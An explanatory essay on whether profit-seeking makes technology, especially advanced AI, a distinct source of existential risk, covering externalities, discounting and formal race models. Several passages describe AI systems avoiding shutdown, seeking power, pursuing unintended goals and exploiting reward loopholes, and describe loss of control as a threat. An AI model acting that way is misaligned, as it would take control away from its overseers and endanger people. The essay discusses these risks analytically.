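# Profit-seeking incentives in arguments about existential risk from technology

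## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Some technologies could in principle kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently and drastically worse off. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual candidates. People who take that possibility seriously disagree about how much of the danger comes from the pursuit of profit.

The question was hard to avoid in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, in offerings that could value them in the trillions of dollars. Both are American frontier AI companies, the field's term for firms, Google among them, that train the most capable AI systems of their time. In one September week, according to the Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced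 that he was quitting over fears that self-improving AI could destroy humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that the offering had been delayed until then. Anthropic went ahead in November and raised a record $81.3 billion. On the day trading began, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed losing control of increasingly powerful systems among the risks of AI and promised that the company would not bend to business pressure, in a message quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

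### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One example is the release of an engineered virus that leaves no survivors. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, also include a permanent dystopia, in which people survive but cannot recover what they lost. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale from which humanity could still recover, such as another pandemic like the influenza of 1918, which killed tens of millions. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Hendrycks and colleagues call both kinds of risk "catastrophic", while Venkatesh (2025), in *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, uses "catastrophic risk" for the chance that society ends altogether.

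The two kinds differ in more than size. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, writes the value of the future as

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(cₜ) · Sₜ dt

Here cₜ is what people consume at time t, u(cₜ) is the wellbeing they get from it, and ρ is the rate at which the calculation discounts wellbeing that comes later. E stands for an average over possible futures, weighted by how probable each one is. Sₜ equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A war or a pandemic pushes cₜ down for some years, after which it climbs back. Extinction switches Sₜ to 0 for good, and everything that would have followed drops out of the sum. (A permanent dystopia fits the formula less neatly: people survive, so Sₜ stays at 1, and the loss shows up as wellbeing that never recovers.)

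A profit incentive is the gain that a firm's owners, investors or managers expect from an action, whether or not the firm has rivals. A drug company with a monopoly has one if it stands to earn more by cutting a year off its safety trials. Competitive pressure is the disadvantage of acting more cautiously than a rival, which may be a firm, a state or a laboratory. An army that requires a human decision before every shot is under competitive pressure if the enemy's weapons fire faster without one. A contest is a race when being first is worth so much that each side gives up safety for speed.

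An externality is an effect on other people that is not reflected in the price the actor pays or receives. Venkatesh gives the example of a smoker whose neighbours dislike the smell but cannot raise the price of his cigarettes. A catastrophic AI incident would be a much larger case. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic warned in the papers for its share sale that such an incident could do so much damage that the company could not get insurance against it. Other people would then bear whatever damage the company could not pay for.

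A public good, such as clean air, is something everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it, so markets supply too little of it. Venkatesh and the Australian Treasury lecture both treat human survival as a public good. If one country pays for better surveillance of new diseases, every country is safer, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. The lecture writes the shortfall as MSB(M) > MPB(M), meaning that a little more effort M to reduce the risk brings a larger benefit to society (the marginal social benefit) than to whoever makes the effort (the marginal private benefit). The payer need not be a company for this inequality to hold.

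### Three claims that people run together

Someone who blames existential risk on profit may be making any of these claims:

- Profit-seeking raises the risk at all, compared with a world in which nobody had that reason to act and no other motive filled the gap.
- Profit-seeking raises the risk by more than the motive that would have taken its place, which might be military advantage, national prestige or plain curiosity. A cause that passes this test is a distinctive source of risk.
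- The historical record of harm supports one or both of the claims above.

How much risk profit-seeking adds depends on what would happen without it, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the chance that a technology ends humanity this century is 10% if companies develop it for profit, and 2% if nobody has a strong reason to develop it. Profit-seeking then raises the risk by eight percentage points. But suppose that governments would develop the technology for their armies if the companies didn't, and that the chance would then be 9%. Profit-seeking is still a distinctive source of risk, but it adds only one point, so removing it would achieve very little. If the figure for governments were 14% instead, the companies would be making the world safer than it would otherwise be, even though what they are doing is dangerous.

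Much of the dispute depends on a comparison with a world nobody can observe, in which someone else develops the technology for reasons other than profit. An argument that profit-seeking leads companies to take risks may be correct without showing whether the risks would be lower in that world.

History is limited evidence for either claim. A count of the people companies have killed with dangerous products is evidence about whether profit-seeking does harm. It doesn't show what a government ministry would have done with the same products, so it cannot by itself establish that profit is a distinctive source of risk. Humanity also survived all of these harms, so reasoning from them to extinction requires assuming that whatever made people careless about the smaller danger would make them careless about the larger one. That assumption might be false, because an owner willing to sell a product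 that kills strangers still has a strong reason not to sell one that would kill everyone, including him.

### Externality and race

Profit-seeking could lead to existential risk by way of an externality or by way of a race, and these are different mechanisms.

The externality can arise even when a company has no rivals. Venkatesh imagines that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a technology, perhaps a kind of AI, that is slightly useful but significantly raises the risk of human extinction. Suppose also that no other company has anything like it. Alphabet's shareholders want to stay alive, so the company would consider the danger to them when deciding whether to release the technology, but not the danger to anyone else. If it had eight million shareholders, it would be taking into account about a thousandth of the roughly eight billion lives at risk, and no future lives. Everyone else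 could in theory pay Alphabet to hold back, but too few would, because each person would benefit whether or not he paid. So the release can be profitable for Alphabet and terrible for everyone taken together.

A race does not require a profit motive, because the competitors may be seeking supremacy or survival rather than money. For example, two states may each believe that whichever first fields a new weapon will dominate the other. Both would be better off if both tested the weapon thoroughly. But a state that tests while its enemy hurries risks being dominated, so both hurry and end up with a weapon less safe than either wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues describe similar pressure on AI developers, which could drive them to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in nobody's interest.

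| | With a rival | Without a rival |
|---|---|---|
| For profit | OpenAI and Anthropic compete to build AI systems smarter than humans | Alphabet, in the imagined case, releases a dangerous technology that nobody else has |
| Not for profit | The United States and the Soviet Union come close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 | The cult Aum Shinrikyo attacks the Tokyo subway with poison in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world |

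The Cuban case is a nearly pure example of rivalry without profit. American warships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and the captain and the political officer on board both agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Hendrycks and colleagues credit the flotilla commander, Vasili Arkhipov, with talking the captain out of it. Clear cases with neither profit nor a rival are harder to find. A cult that wants the world to end is an extreme example. A more ordinary candidate is an experiment mentioned in the Australian Treasury lecture, in which researchers altered the mousepox virus so that it became fully lethal in mice and vaccination stopped working. Scientists do compete for priority and grants, though, so the absence of rivals is less certain in that case.

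Most real cases mix the mechanisms, which is probably why writers so often treat them as one. Venkatesh, discussing a firm that burns coal, writes that capitalist firms must seek profit "on pain of being outcompeted". The harm is an externality because the people whom the carbon dioxide hurts cannot charge the firm for it. The threat from competitors is competitive pressure, which explains why an owner with a conscience may feel unable to stop. Even without competitors, the emissions would still cost the firm nothing. A state that ran the plant without seeking profit might still burn coal to keep up with other states.

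Governments create externalities too. A government that tests a weapon upwind of its neighbours imposes a harm that it does not bear. The Australian Treasury lecture argues that both firms and states have strong reasons to build up dangerous capability, which brings "profits or strategic advantage", and weaker reasons to build defences, whose benefits spill over to rivals and later generations. Identifying a danger as an externality is therefore not enough to show that profit is to blame for it.

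### The main views and where they part

Venkatesh argues that profit-seeking is a distinct source of existential risk, since people who do not yet exist cannot pay today's companies to protect them. Hendrycks and colleagues blame competition, which can push armies as well as companies into taking risks. The AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark similarly told the Hindustan Times in September 2026 that the heads of the AI companies were well-meaning people trapped in a "race to the bottom".

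Others think that governments, militaries and concentrated power are the larger danger. One reason is that a state has the money, trained staff and secrecy to get around simple controls, a point the Australian Treasury lecture reports from Yassif, Korol and Kane's work on biological weapons. Some writers also think that markets restrain danger more than they create it. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) comes close to this position, although it defends markets and democracy together. It argues that liberal institutions have steered their societies past earlier predictions of crisis, and that the case for those institutions largely survives the arrival of transformative AI.

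If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it may make little difference whether the makers of AI want money. The Australian Treasury lecture sums up their argument in the phrase "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". They think a sufficiently powerful AI system would more likely than not have goals its makers did not intend.

A separate dispute is about whether profit motivates the warnings themselves. President Trump suggested in September 2026 that safety was not the only reason AI executives had called for a slower pace. The Hindustan Times also reported that some critics regard past warnings by Amodei and others about job losses as marketing stunts. A profit incentive of this kind would distort what the public hears about the risk, but would not necessarily increase the risk itself.

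The disagreements come down to a handful of questions:

- If companies stopped developing a dangerous technology for profit, who would develop it instead, and would they be more careful?
- Does harm to other people come back to a company soon enough, through lost customers, lawsuits or a falling share price, to make it careful in advance? Even if it usually does, would it do so for a disaster that left no customers and no courts?
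- Do firms under pressure from investors or rivals in fact spend less on safety?
- Is the technology safe in some hands and dangerous in others, or equally dangerous in all of them?
- How far can deaths from products, wars and accidents, all of which humanity survived, guide a judgement about extinction?

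## The view that profit-seeking is a distinct source of existential risk

Venkatesh, a philosopher at King's College London, makes one of the most detailed cases for blaming profit-seeking for existential risk. He criticizes capitalism, which he defines as an economic structure in which private owners competing in markets make most decisions about what to produce. An economy can be more or less capitalist. He is fairly confident that concern for people in the far future is a reason to make today's economy less capitalist, but less confident that it is a reason to replace capitalism altogether.

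His definition includes competition, so part of his argument is about competitive pressure. But his two main economic arguments would apply even to a company without rivals. One is that most of the people who would lose from extinction cannot pay anyone to prevent it. The other is that investors care too little about what happens long after they invest.

### Survival as a public good

Venkatesh starts from the idea that human survival is a public good, which he takes from fellow philosophers Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), and Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020).

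Suppose Alphabet had a technology that made human extinction much less likely. Its shareholders would want the company to use it because it would protect their own lives. Billions of other people would benefit too, including the owners of Alphabet's competitors, but most of them would leave others to pay for it. So a profit-maximising Alphabet would use the technology only if it cost less than its own shareholders would pay for the extra safety.

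The gap could be large. In a hypothetical case where each person alive would pay $100 for the improvement in their chances, Alphabet's eight million shareholders would pay $800 million in total, and the world's eight billion people would pay $800 billion. If the technology cost $10 billion to deploy, Alphabet would leave it unused, although it would be worth eighty times that much to the people now alive.

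Counting future people makes the gap far larger. Venkatesh uses an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who expect about 10¹⁴ future people on their most conservative assumption, ten thousand times as many as are alive today. He notes that other researchers get much lower figures by extrapolating from falling birth rates. As Bostrom pointed out, future people could not pay Alphabet even if everyone now alive had agreed on how to share the bill. They also could not pay it to hold back the dangerous technology in Venkatesh's other example.

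Markets sometimes give people today a reason to serve later generations. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of a forester choosing between oaks and redwoods that nobody will fell for centuries. She plans to sell the forest during her lifetime, and the price she gets will depend on what her buyer expects the next buyer to pay, and so on down to whoever finally sells the timber. So she has a reason to plant what the timber's eventual buyers will want. Venkatesh replies that this chain of sales could easily break. A government may seize the forest, people may abolish money or come to think it wrong to sell trees, or civilisation may collapse. The longer the chain has to last, the less it will influence what she plants. A company that prevents extinction is in a worse position than the forester, because it can't sell humanity's survival to a buyer who will charge later generations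 for it.

This is a strong argument that companies left to themselves would do too little about existential risk, but it doesn't establish who would do more. A country of 80 million people has about a hundredth of the world's population, so a government that cared equally about all its citizens and nobody else would ignore 99% of the people at risk and everyone not yet born. That hundredth is better than Alphabet's thousandth, though. Governments have sometimes acted on such risks despite this limited incentive. NASA, for example, looks for asteroids that might hit the Earth. But the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba even though it had no shareholders.

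### Why investors count the future for less

A discount rate measures how much value a benefit loses by arriving later. Someone who would rather have $20 today than $20 in a month, but would wait a month for $30, has a positive one. At a yearly rate r, a benefit of X that arrives in t years is worth this much today:

X / (1 + r)ᵗ

Investors base their discount rate largely on the real interest rate, meaning the return on lending after inflation, because they could always earn that instead. Venkatesh uses 1.7% a year, the US government's estimate of the average real return on its long-term debt over 30 years. At that rate, $20 grows to 20 × 1.017¹⁰⁰, or about $108, in a century, so an investor would rather have $20 now than $100 in a hundred years. In a thousand years the $20 would grow to about $419 million, so the investor would also rather have $20 now than $400 million then.

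Venkatesh contrasts investors with a social planner who cares about future people as much as present ones. The planner would discount future benefits only for the chance that society won't survive to enjoy them. Nicholas Stern, in his 2007 review of the economics of climate change, put that chance at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century. The table shows today's value of a $100 benefit at each rate.

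| Years until the benefit arrives | At 1.7% a year | At 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $84 | $99 |
| 100 | $19 | $90 |
| 1,000 | Less than a thousandth of a cent | $37 |

Why should the investor's rate be the higher one? If humanity dies out, capital markets die with it. But capital markets can also fail while society survives, for example because a revolution abolishes private ownership or a government confiscates the investor's property. So he has every reason to discount that the planner has, plus some of his own. Managers have more still. An investor can spread his money over many firms, whereas a manager depends on one, and he may have retired or died by the time a slow project pays off. Counting only the risk of not being there to collect, the rates are roughly:

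- planner: c
- investor: c + m
- manager: c + m + f + q

Here c is the yearly chance that society ends, m the chance that capital markets fail while society survives, f the chance that the firm fails while markets survive, and q the chance that the manager leaves while the firm survives. None of these can be negative, so on this reasoning the manager can never be more patient than the investor, nor the investor more patient than the planner. Paying managers in shares helps a little, but only makes them as patient as other owners. Many investors also want returns within a few years and reward managers who deliver them.

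The order of the rates is more convincing than the size of the gap between them. Interest rates partly reflect the expectation that later people will be richer, so that an extra dollar will do them less good. Economists express this in the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, where δ is the discount rate on wellbeing, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If δ is 0.1%, g is 1.6% and η is 1, a planner who cared equally about every generation would also discount dollars at 1.7%. Venkatesh says in a footnote that he is ultimately concerned with wellbeing and uses dollars for illustration, but comparing a 1.7% rate for dollars with Stern's 0.1% rate for wellbeing still exaggerates how much investors neglect the future.

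Discounting also matters less when the danger is near. If AI might kill everyone within ten years, an investor who discounts at 1.7% a year still counts at least 84% of the loss. His impatience could explain why he ignores the climate of the year 2300, but it can't explain much carelessness about AI. For AI, it matters more that he counts his own life and not other people's.

Governments may be no more patient than companies. Politicians answer to living voters, as Venkatesh concedes, and a minister who expects to lose the next election may have a higher q than most chief executives. A fair argument would therefore compare real managers with real ministers rather than with an ideal planner. Venkatesh answers that voters can be somewhat altruistic, while a company that puts other people ahead of profit will lose out to companies that don't. He also points to economic research on "patient capital",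 the public money that funds research with large but slow returns. This is some reason to expect governments to do better, but it depends on voters caring about people who will live long after them, and he doesn't show that many of them vote that way.

### The objection from growth

Defenders of capitalism can reply that it has made people much richer, and that this benefits future generations too. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that markets look better the more weight we give the distant future, because growth compounds. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about 7.2 times as large after a century, while one that grows by 1% is 2.7 times as large. If markets make growth even slightly faster, the gain to later generations might outweigh everything that markets neglect.

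Venkatesh has four replies:

- Capitalism may not deserve the credit. The same centuries brought fossil fuels, modern medicine, colonisation, democracy and the potato, and historians struggle to separate their effects. He does accept that comparisons such as North and South Korea are some evidence for capitalism.
- An arrangement that produced growth in the past may not be the best one for producing it in future. Economists already worry about long-term stagnation, and climate change makes growth harder.
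- Growth cannot compound forever. MacAskill calculates that 2% a year for 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy.
- Growth may not make people better off. Extra income does less for the rich than for the poor, and capitalist growth brought factory farming and weapons of mass destruction along with its benefits.

The first two replies can support either side, because if nobody knows what caused modern growth, nobody knows whether it would continue under a different system. The third is decisive against any argument that relies on growth over tens of thousands of years, but it doesn't affect arguments about the next few centuries.

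The weapons matter most for existential risk, because growth may make extinction more likely. Suppose faster growth made everyone who will ever live 10% better off, and that extinction, if it came, came at once. If we multiply the benefit by the chance of being around to enjoy it, the growth would be worth having as long as it added less than about nine percentage points to the risk, since 1.1 × 0.91 is roughly 1. Cowen's defence therefore depends on the added risk being small. Venkatesh doesn't estimate that risk, and he cites economists on both sides of the question.

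### Why owners resist correction

Governments can correct externalities without abolishing capitalism, by taxing what is harmful and subsidising what is useful. They can also fund protection directly, and Venkatesh mentions public ownership of dangerous industries as another option. He thinks all of these measures would help, but worries that owners will block them or later undo them. Owners tend to want lower taxes and less regulation than the average voter, and they have unusual power to influence policy because they can refuse to invest, own much of the press, and pay for lobbying and election campaigns. He cites research by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that American policy matches the preferences of business groups and the richest citizens better than those of the average citizen.

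Governments have sometimes acted against owners' interests, for example by banning child labour and restricting pollution, usually under pressure from unions, social movements or voters. Venkatesh replies that future people can't join a union or vote. This is true, but it matters less for extinction than for climate change in the distant future. Anything that would kill everyone in 2040 would kill many people who can vote in 2030, and they could want a law against it even if they didn't care about future generations.

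Venkatesh gives a hypothetical example in which executives' concern for the long term does not prevent the release of a dangerous technology. Alphabet's chief executive refuses to release it, profits suffer, investors put their money elsewhere, and the company fires him. His successor cares just as much about the long term, but she releases the technology because a less scrupulous competitor will probably release something similar anyway.

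He gives a real example from banking. Chuck Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, at first kept the bank out of the boom in securities based on American mortgages. Its profits and share price fell behind its rivals', and from 2005, two years before the financial crisis, he authorised a rapid expansion into the business.

Both stories are better evidence about competitive pressure than about the profit incentive, because rivals cause much of what goes wrong in them. A monopolist could refuse to release a dangerous product without losing customers to anyone. But its shareholders might still demand a return on what they had spent developing it, and they could replace a manager who wouldn't give them one.

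Venkatesh ends by asking whether another system would do better, a part of his argument he calls more speculative than the rest. He notes that even capitalist countries rely on the state for schools and roads, and that volunteers produce Wikipedia. These examples show that people can supply public goods without seeking profit. But a school benefits people who are alive and voting within a few years, so it is weak evidence that the same institutions would protect people who don't exist yet. Venkatesh gives good reasons to think that profit-seeking raises the risk of extinction. But he offers very little evidence that states or cooperatives handle dangerous technology more carefully, which he would need to show that profit-seeking is a distinctive source of that risk.

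### Replacing labour as the prize

*Can Humanity Survive AI?*, an essay by the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) in the socialist magazine Jacobin, makes the case against profit-seeking in AI in particular. The leading companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Lovely describes as a system at least as good as humans at almost any intellectual task. An obedient AGI would be an employer's ideal worker. It would never tire or need a break, and Lovely adds in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, his summary of the essay, that it would not join a union or draw a wage.

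Lovely's book *Obsolete* (2026) is about this attempt to replace human labour. In an excerpt from its first chapter, *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, he complains that the term AGI directs attention to whether a machine thinks like a human. He prefers "Obsoleting Machine", meaning a machine that produces labour. According to Jacobin's review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, he also stresses how openly the companies have talked about doing away with human work.

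*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would have a present value of about $10 quadrillion. This is more than 16,000 times the $600 billion that, by Lovely's account, companies invested in AI between 2020 and 2022. An investor who gave his company a one-in-a-thousand chance of capturing a tenth of the $10 quadrillion would think that chance worth $1 trillion.

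The most direct way a prize of this size could increase the danger is by attracting money. Bengio and colleagues report that private capital now supplies the vast majority of investment in AI research and development, and they expect much more of it. If governments would have spent less than private investors have, the pursuit of profit has brought powerful AI closer and left less time to learn how to control it. This is probably the best argument that profit is a distinctive source of risk from AI. It fails if governments would have spent as much, and they might have, since a state that owned such a machine would gain both its output and a military advantage.

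Profit-seeking also affects the kind of AI that companies build. Bengio and colleagues distinguish systems that only explain and predict from agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. They think agents are much more dangerous, because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire power. But an employer who wants to replace a worker needs a system that can do the job without supervision, and that independence also makes the system hard to control. In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Financial Times that the company would make its agents "more and more powerful" and that he expected a good deal of business value to come from them.

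A valuable system would be hard to turn off even if it did nothing to resist, because its owners and everyone whose business depended on it would lose a lot of money. Lovely compares the task to unplugging the New York Stock Exchange.

This can happen even if the people in charge aren't greedy. A developer at a leading AI company told Lovely that its leaders mostly want profit as a way of raising funds, since they expect money to become unnecessary because of AI. But the investors who supply the funds then push for profit, and the leaders can end up having to pursue it for them.

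Lovely describes the result as companies "externalizing risks the rest of us never agreed to bear". An elected government would at least have to consider what its voters think of those risks, which is a reason to expect more caution from it. This reason does not apply to a dictatorship, or to a democratic government that develops the technology in secret.

Neither source treats profit as the only motive. Lovely also mentions the glory of creating a superintelligence, which the AI researcher Richard Sutton has said would be the greatest intellectual achievement of all time. Bengio and colleagues list national security and self-deception alongside the profit incentive, and don't say which matters most. They compare companies taking risks that could ruin everyone to the Cuban missile crisis, in which neither side was trying to make money.

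### Corporations as misaligned machines

Some writers think that corporations already behave like the machines people are afraid of. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists find this believable because it resembles the companies they know, since technology start-ups also try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors until they have a monopoly. Most adults can stop and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea, and presumably the people who run corporations can too. But Chiang argues that under capitalism they aren't rewarded for doing so and learn to let the market decide what is good.

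AI researchers would call the strawberry picker misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal other than the one its makers wanted. This can happen when the makers reward a system for something that usually goes along with what they want. A system good enough at earning the reward will find ways to get it that they never intended. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to writing a law with no loopholes when people can gain by obeying its letter and ignoring its purpose. Profit is a reward with the same weakness. A factory's owner can increase it by making something that people want, but also by dumping waste in a river and leaving others to deal with the damage.

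Unlike the strawberry-picking AI, which has no use for people, a corporation needs customers and workers, and its shareholders would die in an extinction too. Its employees can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and a court can close it down. Chiang's comparison may explain why a company would be careless with other people's lives, but not why it would wipe out its own market, unless the people in charge had misjudged the danger.

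Chiang didn't think superintelligent AI was a real threat. He thought billionaires expected such a machine to pursue its goals ruthlessly because they had done so themselves, and he was far more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. Lovely accepts the comparison but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he writes that when left-wing friends tell him capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, "it's not exactly reassuring." If people already struggle to restrain large companies, they will probably find it harder to restrain one that owns a machine more capable than humans.

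In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts Chiang's point but says it applies to much more than companies. Evolution favours whatever reproduces, capitalism whatever makes money, and politics whatever wins elections. A politician who does only what will win the next election may ignore a danger twenty years away for much the same reason as a chief executive who does only what will raise the share price.

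## The view that any competition would produce the same risk

Alexander (2014) had described the same problem in *Meditations on Moloch*, four years before he replied to Chiang, and there companies were only one example of it. He imagines people competing for something, such as money or votes. One of them finds he can get more of it by giving up something else he values, perhaps his leisure or his safety. He gets ahead, and the others have to copy him or drop out. Once they have all copied him, nobody is ahead any more and everyone has lost what they gave up. Alexander calls this a multipolar trap.

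Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* gives an example in which nobody is trying to make money. A public school system moved the start of its year from late August to early August to give pupils more time to prepare for the year-end standardized tests. Other schools then have a reason to do the same. If they all do, no school ranks higher than before, and every pupil loses part of the summer. In a passage quoted in the slides *Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory*, Alexander writes that capitalism is "definitely a piece of it, even a big piece", but he does not think it is the whole.

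Writers on AI have applied the idea to both companies and states. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), discusses externalities and competition together as reasons someone might deploy a system despite the danger of losing control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues blame competition for the risks that both companies and armies take, and think a government might accept some risk of human extinction to avoid its own defeat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites Carlsmith, suggests that officials might tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

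If these writers are right, rivals will give up anything that doesn't help them win, regardless of why they want to win. Removing the profit motive from AI development would change who competes, but the competitors would be just as careless. Profit would then create risk in the same way as any other reason to compete.

Alexander lists several things that have held competition back, including spare resources, physical limits and people's ability to coordinate. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that he is still too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish. If they were only 95% selfish, it says, niceness could win. It is hard to judge from examples how much concern for others would be enough, so economists have built models of the race in which they can vary what the rivals want and see whether the danger changes.

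### The first model of the AI race

Economists had studied races to invent things since the 1970s, but the loser of a patent race loses only money. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added the risk of a disaster that would harm everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies their model to firms.

Each firm has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a firm's score in the race is c − s, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's technology is safe with probability s, using the level of safety that the winner chose. Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another firm wins safely, a losing firm gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A firm doesn't care who wins if its enmity is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster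 if its enmity is 1.

Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking gives the follower a payoff of about s − Δ, and letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. So the follower will overtake if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level no higher than Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.4, it can choose a level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%.

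Enmity in this formula depends on what the rivals want and what they expect to happen if they lose, so the risk can differ between kinds of competition even though the formula has no term for profit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* notes that a firm may prefer a competitor's victory to a disaster, for example because the disaster would wreck an economy it depends on. Two states that each expected the winner to conquer the loser would probably have an enmity close to 1. On those assumptions, a race for profit would be less dangerous than a race for supremacy.

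### How rivals who fear disaster end up reckless

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players that might be companies or countries each develop a version of the same technology and then compete. This drops the assumption that only the first to succeed matters. Polborn introduces the problem with the example of the Manhattan Project scientists, who were not seeking commercial gain and worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

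The model has four ingredients:

- Restraint. Each player chooses a level x. Polborn calls it the degree of restraint, but a higher x means fewer restrictions and a more powerful technology. For an AI system, x measures what the system may do on its own.
- The shared loss. A catastrophe costs every player 1. Its probability is F(x) for the highest x that anyone has chosen, so one careless player endangers all of them. Below some level of x there is no danger.
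- The prize. Winning is worth π to a player, and surviving as a loser is worth 0. If π is 0.1, the player would accept one more percentage point of catastrophe in exchange for ten more points of winning.
- The decisiveness of an advantage, α. A player's chance of winning is its own xᵅ divided by the sum of everyone's xᵅ. When α is 1, a player with twice its only rival's x wins two times in three. When α is 10, it wins 99.9% of the time.

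Player i's expected payoff is then

Uᵢ = [1 − F(x_max)] · (xᵢᵅ / Σxⱼᵅ) · πᵢ − F(x_max)

The first part is the chance that everyone survives, multiplied by the chance of winning and by the prize. The second part is the chance of a catastrophe.

The danger depends only on the least restricted technology, so a player with tighter restrictions than another can loosen them a little and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger. It will keep doing so until its restrictions are as loose as the loosest player's. In equilibrium, where no player gains by changing course alone, all players therefore have the same level of restrictions, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others.

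Once the players are level, one that goes further adds to the danger and bears that danger too, so going further is worthwhile only if the prize is large enough. The player with the largest prize, π, is the first to find it worthwhile, and when it moves, the others are behind again and have to follow. The most reckless player therefore sets the level for everyone, and making one of the others more cautious has no effect.

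Full recklessness is always an equilibrium in this model. If everyone else has dropped every restriction, the chance of a catastrophe is already as high as it can get, so a player who showed restraint would lose without reducing it. There may also be a much safer equilibrium, which Polborn, following the economist Jack Hirshleifer, thinks would be the natural one for the players to settle on. If the players moved one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones had done, they would reach the safest equilibrium.

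That safest equilibrium is still not very safe if a small advantage is likely to decide the contest. For N players it has to satisfy

(N − 1)/N² · π/(1 + π/N) · α ≤ ε(x)

where π is the most reckless player's prize. The left side is the temptation to loosen restrictions a little further. On the right is what Polborn calls the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when restrictions become 1% looser. If the chance of survival fell from 60% to 58.8%, which is a fiftieth of its value, the elasticity would be 2. The players keep loosening until the right side catches up with the left.

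With a prize of 0.1 and an α of 1, the left side is 1/4 × 0.1/1.05, or about 0.024, for two players and 4/25 × 0.1/1.02, or about 0.016, for five. With an α of 10, both values are ten times higher, so loosening must do ten times as much damage to the chance of survival before it stops being worthwhile.

Polborn turns this into a probability by assuming that the danger rises in proportion to x. The elasticity is then p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of a catastrophe. With a prize of 0.1, his formula gives these chances in the safest equilibrium, provided that dropping all restrictions would be more dangerous still:

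| Decisiveness (α) | Two players | Five players | Ten players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 19% | 14% | 8% |
| 30 | 42% | 32% | 21% |

With two players and an α of 30, each accepts a 42% chance of catastrophe to compete for a prize worth a tenth of what that player would lose in the catastrophe. Each player's expected payoff is about −0.39. If both stayed at a completely safe level, each would have an even chance of the prize and an expected payoff of 0.05. Neither can bring about this outcome alone, because a player who holds back while the other does not will almost certainly lose the prize.

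Competitors can create this risk without greed or hatred, as long as they want to win at least a little and small advantages count for a lot. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) similarly find that a race between states to field a dangerous military technology is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance gives a larger chance of victory.

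### Whether more rivals make the race worse

In Polborn's model, two rivals are the worst case, at least when the prize is worth less than survival. Adding more rivals makes each one a little more careful. He calls this surprising, since pollution and most other externalities get worse as the number of people causing them grows.

A year later he and two colleagues reached a different conclusion. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of what they call doom. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. In their university's account of the research (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda says that every firm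 that joins the race makes it riskier.

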